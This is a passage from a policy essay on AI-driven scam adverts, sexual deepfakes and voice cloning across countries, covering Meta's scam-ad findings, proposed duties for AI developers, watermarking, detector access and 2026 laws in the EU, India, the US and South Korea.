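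The Commission also found that Meta didn't have adequate measures to detect fake accounts that publish scam adverts in bulk, and that users lacked good tools for reporting them. It says the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. It suggests verifying advertisers, training human reviewers better and sharing warnings with banks.

Meta rejected the findings. It told the Associated Press that it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in a year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Without the number of scam adverts that got through, that figure doesn't show how well Meta is doing. Meta can still reply, and the Commission must confirm its findings before it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion at 2025 levels.

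The EU has some of the best moderator coverage and strongest laws in the world, so the Commission's finding is good evidence that scam adverts are also widespread in protected markets. It doesn't show that Europeans see as many of them as Nigerians do. A billion views is about two for each person in the EU, and the announcement doesn't give an exact total or a period. The Commission could produce a figure because it can demand data from Meta, and Nigeria's regulators have not demanded it.

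An estimate for the whole EU can also hide differences between its languages. The complaints that helped the investigation came through regulators in Ireland, Austria and the Czech Republic, and the announcement has no breakdown by country. The alliance's *New study reveals 63% of Southeast Asians experienced scams in past year* cites a finding from Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms. Of the reported scam content that the centre reviewed after platforms had left it online, 86% broke the platforms' own rules. People tend to appeal the worst mistakes, so the rate for all reports is probably much lower.

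The returns on scam adverts may explain why the evidence looks so mixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scammer spends $100 on adverts in each of two countries, and that one view in 10,000 produces a victim. In the rich country a thousand views cost $5, so the scammer gets 20,000 views and two victims, who lose $1,000 each. In the poor country a thousand views cost $1, so the scammer gets 100,000 views and ten victims, who lose $140 each. The scammer takes $2,000 from the rich country and $1,400 from the poor one. Both campaigns are profitable, so both countries get scams, and the poor country has five times as many victims even though it loses less money.

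This happens when protection is the same in both countries. If Meta then blocks half the adverts in the rich country and none in the poor one, the poor country becomes the better target. So protection can change where scammers spend their money, as it did when Taiwan introduced its law, even if it is not the main reason they first choose a country.

### The same advert in different countries

A direct test would be to submit identical adverts to a platform in several countries and count how many get through. Horwitz's experiment comes closest. His adverts ran in both rich and poorer countries and were kept out only where advertiser verification was compulsory, which suggests that the identity check mattered more than wealth or language. But adverts from ordinary accounts, without the agencies' protection, might have been rejected more often in some countries than in others.

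The Nigerian fact-checker Olayinka's comparison of two wellness adverts points the other way, but chance could easily explain the result of a single pair.

A proper test would cost little. Researchers could write scam adverts that clearly break the rules, translate them, and submit each one from new accounts with the same history in, say, Germany, Nigeria and Bangladesh. Setting the start date a week ahead would let them record the platform's decision and cancel the adverts before anyone saw them. If the platform approved 20% of the adverts in Germany and 40% in Nigeria, about 80 adverts per country would usually be enough to detect the difference. Submitting each advert in both English and the local language would also separate the effect of language from the effect of the country.

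This would test only Meta's first review. Meta may catch many adverts later, once users report them, but some people would already have fallen victim by then.

### Cases that nobody records

Most people who lose money to a scam never appear in official statistics, even in rich countries. Gallup found that victims reported only 13% of American scams to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. Most of those who told anyone went to their bank or payment service. Among victims who made no formal report, 75% didn't believe reporting would help them recover their money. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts reported losses at a record $15.9 billion, less than a quarter of Gallup's estimate.

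The gap between losses and official reports seems wider in Kenya than in the United States. In the alliance's 2026 surveys, 7% of Kenyan adults reported a scam to the authorities and 36% lost money or data. In the United States, the figures were 4% and 9%. If most of those who reported had lost something, about one Kenyan victim in five went to the authorities, compared with more than two in five Americans. Kenya's rate of loss was four times that of the United States, but a comparison based on official reports would make it look less than twice as high.

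*State of Scams in South Africa* (2026) puts the figures there at 6% and 19%, between the two. The 2025 survey found a smaller difference between regions. Around 12% of African victims had told the police, about the same as in Europe and North America, so the size of this bias is uncertain.

Databases of AI incidents have a different bias. Volunteers and researchers compile them mostly from news reports, most of them in English. A deepfake advert gets in if a journalist notices it, an outlet publishes the story and somebody who compiles the database can read it. So much is known about scam adverts in Nigeria and Ghana in large part because both countries have active English-language newsrooms and fact-checkers. Niger and Benin, which border Nigeria, mainly use French and local languages, so an identical advert there might not appear in an English database.

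Both biases hide harm in poorly protected places, so a database in which most victims are American is no evidence that most victims worldwide are American. The biases don't prove that most victims are elsewhere, either. Online panels skew the data in the other direction, as do journalists who seek out neglected countries. Missing data is a reason to collect more, but it isn't evidence of harm in those places.

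Platforms already hold the most useful numbers. For each country, Meta could publish the number of views per user of adverts it later removed as scams, and how long each advert ran before removal. For sexual images, it could publish the time between a report and a human decision, by country and by language. Outside researchers would still need face-to-face surveys in places where many people are offline, with the same questions everywhere. Police could record the victim's, scammer's and bank's countries separately.

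Meta staff have already privately calculated what share of the company's advertising revenue in Taiwan and China came from adverts that broke its rules. The same calculation for Nigeria, Pakistan, Germany and the United States would be a better test than any of the surveys.

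## What AI developers should be required to do

Governments could require AI companies to publish harm figures by country, among other duties. Each company's duties should depend on what it can see and control.

A developer decides what data its model learns from, which requests it refuses and whether it marks its output. If someone else runs the model, the developer never sees who the customer and victim are or where the images it generates end up. The app maker sees the uploaded photograph, the payment and the customer's country, while the platform sees the adverts, the reports and how far a post spreads.

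The company whose software cloned Senator Akpoti-Uduaghan's voice could have asked for evidence that she had agreed. Meta could have checked who was paying for the advert. If the scammers wrote the script with a chatbot, its developer could have done little, because a request for an enthusiastic investment advert looks like ordinary marketing work.

EU law distinguishes between providers and deployers of AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. An app maker is therefore a provider even if it built its app on someone else's model. A *deployer* uses an AI system professionally, as an advertising agency might.

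### Refusing sexual images of real people

Suppose a student uploads a photograph of a classmate to an image editor and asks to see her without clothes. The editor can refuse because of the wording or because the photograph shows a real person. It can also generate the picture, scan it for nudity and withhold it if it finds any. Scanning the finished picture works regardless of the request's language.

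Scanning a picture takes little computing power compared with generating it. The bigger drawback is that scans also block harmless uses, such as medical illustrations, virtual swimwear try-ons for shoppers, and nude pictures that adults make of themselves. An image-editing tool could allow the last two by asking for a live selfie that matches the photograph.

This duty would have made the most difference to Grok, but it would do little about nudify apps, whose makers sell the pictures that others should refuse to make. Governments have to ban those apps, and platforms have to stop advertising them. The duty also wouldn't have stopped the altered photograph that led to the killing in Kohistan, because the picture wasn't a nude.

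The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make realistic images of a person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. It leaves out pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so many of the bikini and underwear images that researchers counted in January would be legal under it. X's ban on editing people into revealing clothing is broader. A better rule would cover any edit that undresses a person in an uploaded photograph without consent, even if the result shows them in a bikini.

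### Testing in the languages a product is sold in

AI models' safeguards are weaker in some languages than in others. A developer could find the gaps by having native speakers write 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each language, then counting how many of each the model refuses. Mukherjee and Mathew warn that tests translated from English can import ideas of harm that don't fit the local culture.

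They suggest comparing languages by F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

*F1 parity = F1 in the language ÷ F1 in English*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in English but only 60 of 100 in Hausa, and wrongly refuses five harmless requests in each language. Its F1 is 0.95 in English and 0.73 in Hausa. The parity score, the Hausa F1 divided by the English F1, is 77%, even though the model helps with eight times as many harmful requests in Hausa. A model that is equally bad in both languages would score 100%. The law should therefore set a minimum score for each language as well as a limit on the gap.

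If writing a request and judging the reply takes ten minutes, testing one language with about 200 requests takes about 33 hours of paid work. A developer would have to repeat at least the judging for each major release. This testing is cheap for a large company, even in 50 languages, though fixing the problems it finds would cost more.

Testing would have identified the detection tools that couldn't process the Cambodian recording because they didn't support Khmer, but it wouldn't have stopped the English scam adverts in Nigeria.

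### Marking what the model makes

A provenance mark is a watermark or signed record attached to a file that says how it was made. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, set out how companies can meet the EU's marking rules. Companies that sign the code must normally use two marks on images, audio and video:

- Signed metadata is a record inside the file that says AI made or altered the content. A digital signature makes tampering evident.
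- An imperceptible watermark is a pattern hidden in the pixels or sound, which software can read.

Marking a picture with both metadata and a watermark is better than using only one, because they fail in different ways. A screenshot doesn't keep the metadata, for example, but the watermark may survive.

Smaller companies don't have to invent their own watermark. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners on Google's watermarking technology, SynthID. The code also encourages developers to build watermarks into their models, so that app makers get them ready-made.

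The code acknowledges that people can strip marks out. It lets companies add software that recognises their output after the marks are gone, but doesn't require this because such software wasn't yet good enough. A determined forger will probably get past the marks or use a tool that never adds them.

Marks still help catch people who don't bother to remove them. Suppose half the clips a newsroom receives are fake and 60% of the fakes still carry a readable mark. If the newsroom finds a mark, AI almost certainly helped make the clip. If it finds none, the chance that the clip is genuine rises only from 50% to 71%. Labels could therefore mislead viewers who assume that unlabeled clips are real.

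A politician's staff could also misuse AI marks to discredit genuine footage. They could use an AI editor to change the colour of a curtain in a real video, and the file would come back marked as AI-altered. Ghanaian party supporters did something similar when they stamped "FAKE NEWS" on real news cards. The code allows, but does not require, a company's detector to show which part of a file AI changed. Making this compulsory would help journalists see that only the curtain had been changed.

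If the generators had added marks and Facebook had read them, Facebook could have automatically labelled many of the AI election videos in Bangladesh. A weak point of the code is that it only encourages platforms to preserve metadata. Marks wouldn't have helped with the 87% of political falsehoods in Raso's count that didn't involve AI.

### Free access to the detectors

Fact-checkers can use a watermark only if they can read it. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that fact-checkers have had to upload an image by hand to each AI company's checking tool. If companies published specifications or offered automated access, one program could check an image for every company's watermark.

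The EU code requires signatories to provide detectors free of charge. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the detector is expensive to run, but every signatory must give media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups unlimited free access. Signatories must delete uploaded files straight after checking them, which protects a reporter checking a leaked recording. Users can also download a signed result, which would be harder for a platform to dismiss than the evidence one rejected from the Indian fact-checker.

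The code only requires signatories to make the detector available "in the Union", through a public specification, downloadable software or an online service. Anyone in Dhaka could use the first two, but a company could limit the online service to European users. People in Bangladesh would then receive marked files without having access to the tool for reading the marks.

The simplest requirement is to give fact-checkers everywhere the same access that European ones get. If companies relied only on international certification to decide who qualifies, they would exclude fact-checkers who work in languages with few certified organisations, such as Urdu. Local universities and press councils should therefore be able to vouch for applicants too.

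This would have helped just before polling in Bangladesh, because checking a file for marks takes minutes, but it would have been little help to the Ghanaian journalists, who needed to show that a speech was real.

### Consent checks for cloned voices

Voice-cloning companies could check who the customer is, whether the speaker agreed, or both. An identity check gives the police a name to investigate if someone makes a fake. A consent check can prevent the fake by asking the speaker to read a random sentence aloud and comparing that voice with the recording to be cloned. A scammer who has only a television clip of a senator can't get her to read the sentence.

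Many people clone voices legitimately. Gamage and colleagues cite a report that Indian voters received more than 50 million AI voice-clone calls around the 2024 election. A consent check that requires the speaker to read one sentence barely affects a candidate who wants to address voters in several languages.

Consent checks are also cheaper than identity checks, because the service already has software that analyses voices. Meta was quoted $20 or more per identity check, which would be a large cost on a subscription of a few dollars a month. Identity checks also exclude customers without documents, and organised scammers can use fake ones. A reasonable law would require consent checks for every cloned voice and identity checks only for heavy users.

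Consent checks might have stopped the cloned voices in the Nigerian adverts, if the scammers used a commercial service. They won't stop a forger who reuses a clip of the sentence from another fake, a human impersonator, or anyone who runs free cloning software on a laptop.

### Complaints and reports in each country

Developers and app makers, like platforms, need a way for victims to reach them. Under the EU's ban on nudify tools, providers are expected to correct reported misuse, which can't work if victims have nowhere to report it. A victim might ask an image-editing service to block further edits of her photograph, or ask a voice-cloning service to delete its clone of her voice.

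A workable complaints route would have a contact in each country, forms in its main languages and a deadline for a person to reply. Small companies could share a contact. The route should also accept reports from a friend whom the victim has authorised. It would have helped the lawyer in Bangladesh who had no one to reach at the platforms, but it wouldn't help women who don't report abuse because they fear their families.

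Harm reports by country would show governments where the safeguards fail. For each country and language, an AI company could publish the number of complaints, the median time before a person answered, and the share it upheld. Mukherjee and Mathew also recommend comparing how often appeals succeed in different languages. Companies should all use the same format, because the first reports under the EU's moderation template covered different languages and were hard to compare.

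| Duty | Who would carry most of it | Case it might have changed | Case it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse sexual images of real people | App makers, and developers that run their own apps | Grok | Apps built for nudifying |
| Test in every language sold | Developers and app makers | Detectors that didn't support Khmer | English scam adverts in Nigeria |
| Mark output | Developers and app makers | Unlabelled election videos in Bangladesh | Forged news cards |
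| Free detector access | Developers and app makers | Fakes just before Bangladesh's vote | The real speech in Ghana |
| Consent checks for voices | Voice-cloning companies | Cloned voices in Nigerian adverts | Free software on a laptop |
| Complaints route in each country | All three | The Bangladeshi lawyer's clients | Women afraid to complain |
| Harm reports by country | All three | Missing data on where Grok's victims lived | Harm that nobody reports |

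Harm reports wouldn't have prevented any of the cases. Their value is in showing which of the other duties are working.

### The law in December 2026

Some of these duties already exist in law, but no government imposes all of them.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and professional users, including foreign ones whose output is used in the EU | Mark AI output, label deepfakes | National authorities, and the EU's AI Office for some systems |
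| EU ban on nudify tools | The same | Don't sell or use the tools, and keep safeguards on general ones | The same |
| India's 2026 rules | Online intermediaries, including those that offer AI tools | Label synthetic media, block illegal material, obey removal orders within three hours | Central government and courts |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images, and platforms that host users' posts | Remove intimate images within 48 hours of a request | Federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission |
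| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses, including foreign ones that affect Korean users | Tell users about AI, label realistic fakes | Ministry of Science and ICT |

The European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect them. Deployers must tell viewers when they publish a deepfake, with lighter requirements for satire and art. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, but providers with systems already on sale had until 2 December to add marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

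The ban on nudify tools also began to apply on 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. A company violates the ban by selling a system meant to make nudified images. It also violates the ban if its general-purpose system lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images without significant technical modification. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

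Neither EU rule covers a man who uses an app privately to make fake nude images of his former girlfriend. The Commission treats making deepfakes and sharing them on social media as a personal activity, so national criminal law governs his conduct. EU law also doesn't cover an app sold only in Bangladesh if its images never reach Europe.

National authorities and the AI Office, part of the Commission, divide enforcement of the EU's rules. National authorities would deal with a small nudify app built on another company's model. The AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest platforms. Grok appears to fit both of the AI Office's categories. For systems built into platforms, regulators are supposed to start with the platform's own risk assessments, but Vergnolle found no mention of Grok in X's assessments.

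India changed its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later (Bar and Bench, *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content*, 2026). They cover realistic audio and visual material but exclude text, routine editing and documents (Mondaq, *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*). Intermediaries must label synthetic media prominently, embed metadata and use technical measures to block illegal material (LatestLaws, *Rules to regulate AI generated content notified*). The largest social networks must also ask users to declare synthetic posts before publication and use tools to check those declarations (BestMediaInfo, *Govt notifies AI content rules*, 2026).

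DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), from an Indian data security body, says the rules cover services that provide tools for making synthetic media as well as services that spread it. An app like Grok therefore has duties of its own. A developer that only sells a model to other businesses doesn't clearly count as an intermediary. The main penalty is still losing legal protection from liability for users' posts.

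The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The person shown, or someone authorised to act for them, can make the request. The act doesn't limit requests to Americans, so a woman in Dhaka can send one to Meta, but it's unclear whether the Federal Trade Commission would pursue her case. The act doesn't require developers to stop their tools from making these images.

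South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users that they are using it, and must clearly label synthetic images, audio and video that are hard to tell from reality. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea, so regulators have someone local to deal with. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing any.

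Companies have also made voluntary promises. Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Media* sets out good practice for people who make and distribute AI media, and companies can choose to support it. In February 2024, 20 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and X, signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI in that year's elections. Such accords can cover countries that have no relevant law, but nobody can fine a company for breaking them.

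The EU code is voluntary too, but companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50 and prove it some other way. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by 18 November, 103 of which had signed the part on marking. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the voice-cloning company Resemble.ai. Support is wide, but signing doesn't show that a company's marks work.

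### Suing Meta in Kenya

People in countries without such laws can still sue, if a court will hear the case. Meta has argued that Kenyan courts can't hear cases against it because it is a foreign company that doesn't do business there. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the outsourcing firm Sama, sued both companies over working conditions. In February 2023, Kenya's employment court ruled that Meta could be sued. The Court of Appeal agreed in September 2024, in a decision that also covered a case by about 185 other moderators.

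The case closest to AI misuse concerns Ethiopia. Abrham Meareg says that Facebook posts led to the murder of his father, a chemistry professor, during the war in Tigray. He and other petitioners argue that Facebook's recommendation system promoted hatred and that Meta had too few moderators for Ethiopian languages. They want changes to the system and a compensation fund of about $2.4 billion. In April 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case.

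These rulings settled where the cases could be heard, not whether Meta did anything wrong. They still matter because they allowed Ethiopians to bring a case in the country where Facebook's moderators for the region worked. A victim of a deepfake scam might use the same argument, but she would also have to prove that the company's choices caused her loss. Lawsuits are also slow, and a company could avoid them by putting its moderators in a country where courts are less willing to hear such cases.

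### Removal deadlines and censorship

Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* raises concerns about whether India's three-hour takedown deadline respects due process and free expression, and whether companies can comply at all. Three hours leaves no time for an appeal, and a platform that risks losing its legal shield has a strong reason to delete whatever an official flags. If ignoring a valid order costs the platform 50 times as much as deleting an innocent post, the platform is better off deleting whenever the order has more than about a 2% chance of being valid.

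Governments have used such powers against critics. In May 2021, Delhi police visited Twitter's offices after the company labelled a tweet by a ruling-party spokesman as manipulated media. Gamage and colleagues note that critics accused Bangladesh's government of using its 2018 Digital Security Act against journalists and activists, who are also frequent targets of deepfakes. Local representatives would help victims, but a hostile government could threaten the representatives.

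The Indian government's powers over platforms may also be growing. In *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026), MeitY, the IT ministry, requested comments by 14 April on draft rules to strengthen platforms' compliance with its advisories and directions. In May, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) issued a notification under the same law on sending intermediaries notices about unlawful information. When more officials can demand removals, it is harder for outsiders to check their reasons.

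Fast takedown is much easier to justify for intimate images than for political recordings. A sexual fake does most of its damage in the first hours, there is almost never a public interest in keeping it up, and the person shown can say whether she consented. India's rules cut the deadline for users' complaints about such images from 24 hours to two. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* describes this more generally as shortened complaint timelines. Nobody can establish within three hours whether a leaked phone call is real, since even WITNESS's experts took weeks to assess Thiagarajan's recordings.

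A fair law would limit short deadlines to intimate images and require a court order before a platform removes political material. It would also let platforms hide a post while they check it, restore it if the complaint was false, and publish the government orders they receive. Critics say the American act lacks strong protection against false requests, and a bad actor could use it to take down lawful pictures.

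Duties on developers carry less of this risk because refusing to undress someone in an image or adding a watermark doesn't require anyone to judge a political claim.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learned in training, so that anyone can run a copy. The developer of an open-weight model can't see who uses it, block a request or answer a complaint about a picture it made. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

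Before the EU adopted its ban, the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that open-source providers who take proper precautions shouldn't be liable when others misuse their systems. That limit is reasonable because a developer can't control every later copy, and because researchers and small companies in poorer countries benefit from free models, including ones they can adapt to local languages.

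The EU's final text largely follows this approach. Providers must prevent misuse that is possible without significant technical modification, and the corrections expected of them depend on how they released the system. Before release, developers can still remove sexual images from the training data, which makes it harder for users to restore the model's ability to generate them, and build a watermark into the model itself. Signed metadata is weaker on a downloaded model because the secret signing key may be on the user's own machine.

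The app makers are easier to regulate. A nudify app needs customers, so it needs adverts, payments and a place in an app store or on a website. The 11,000 adverts that Indicator found show that these companies operate in public. An app maker that builds on a free model remains fully responsible for its product under EU law. Only the police can deal with a person who runs a model at home and tells nobody.

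### Small companies

Large developers can afford testing and verification more easily than a start-up in Nairobi, so badly designed duties could protect the biggest companies from competition. The EU code lets smaller companies use marks and detectors made by others and charge heavy users for detection, and regulators can consider a company's size when setting fines. The Commission said in July that about half of the signatories at that point were small and recent companies, so the code seems within their reach.

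Small companies shouldn't be exempt from everything, because nudify apps often come from small companies. The ban on undressing people in images should apply to every company from its first customer. Requirements for language tests, local representatives and public reports could start once a company passes a certain number of users in a country. For example, a voice app with 2,000 users in Ghana would need consent checks and an email address for complaints, while one with two million would also need Twi-speaking staff and an annual report.

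### One worldwide rule or each country's law

The main dispute is whether companies should apply the same safeguards everywhere or follow each country's law. X did some of both with Grok. Its block on the Grok account undressing people applied everywhere, but its limits on image generation applied only where it was illegal.

The best argument for one rule for all countries is that once a company has built a filter for Germany, turning it on in Bangladesh takes only a little computing power. Leaving it off exposes women there for no good reason, and they should not have to wait years for a parliament to act. National laws also leave women exposed to users abroad, as with X's geoblock, and can push harm onto other countries, as Taiwan's law on advertiser verification did.

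Defenders of national law reasonably object that, in practice, a few companies, mostly American, would write the worldwide rule under pressure from the governments with the most money and the strictest laws. Participants in the workshops run by Gamage and colleagues strongly preferred locally governed solutions to technical fixes designed elsewhere. Local lawmakers may also recognise dangers that a global rule misses, like the one in Kohistan. And courts can enforce a national law with fines, while companies could ignore a worldwide standard that had no enforcer.

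These arguments are strongest for different kinds of rule. Countries reasonably differ on whether a political speech, a joke about religion or a nude drawing should be legal. But digitally undressing a real woman or cloning her voice without her consent is wrong wherever she lives. Worldwide rules should therefore only ban sexual images of real people made without their consent, require consent for cloned voices, require marks on AI output, and guarantee equal access to the detectors. Countries could add their own rules, as long as those didn't apply to users elsewhere.

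The United States could do the most to enforce these requirements, because many of the largest developers are based there and Congress could require them to apply safeguards to customers abroad. The EU could make worldwide safeguards a condition of selling in Europe. Other countries might resent this as interference, although few governments would openly defend nudify apps.

Poorer countries can act now. Nigeria, for example, could pass a short law requiring any AI service sold there to provide the protections that the company already provides in the EU. Regulators could compare how the service behaves in Lagos and Berlin, without having to design technical standards. A company might threaten to leave, as Meta's staff considered doing in Taiwan, but turning on a filter it already has would cost far less than giving up the market.
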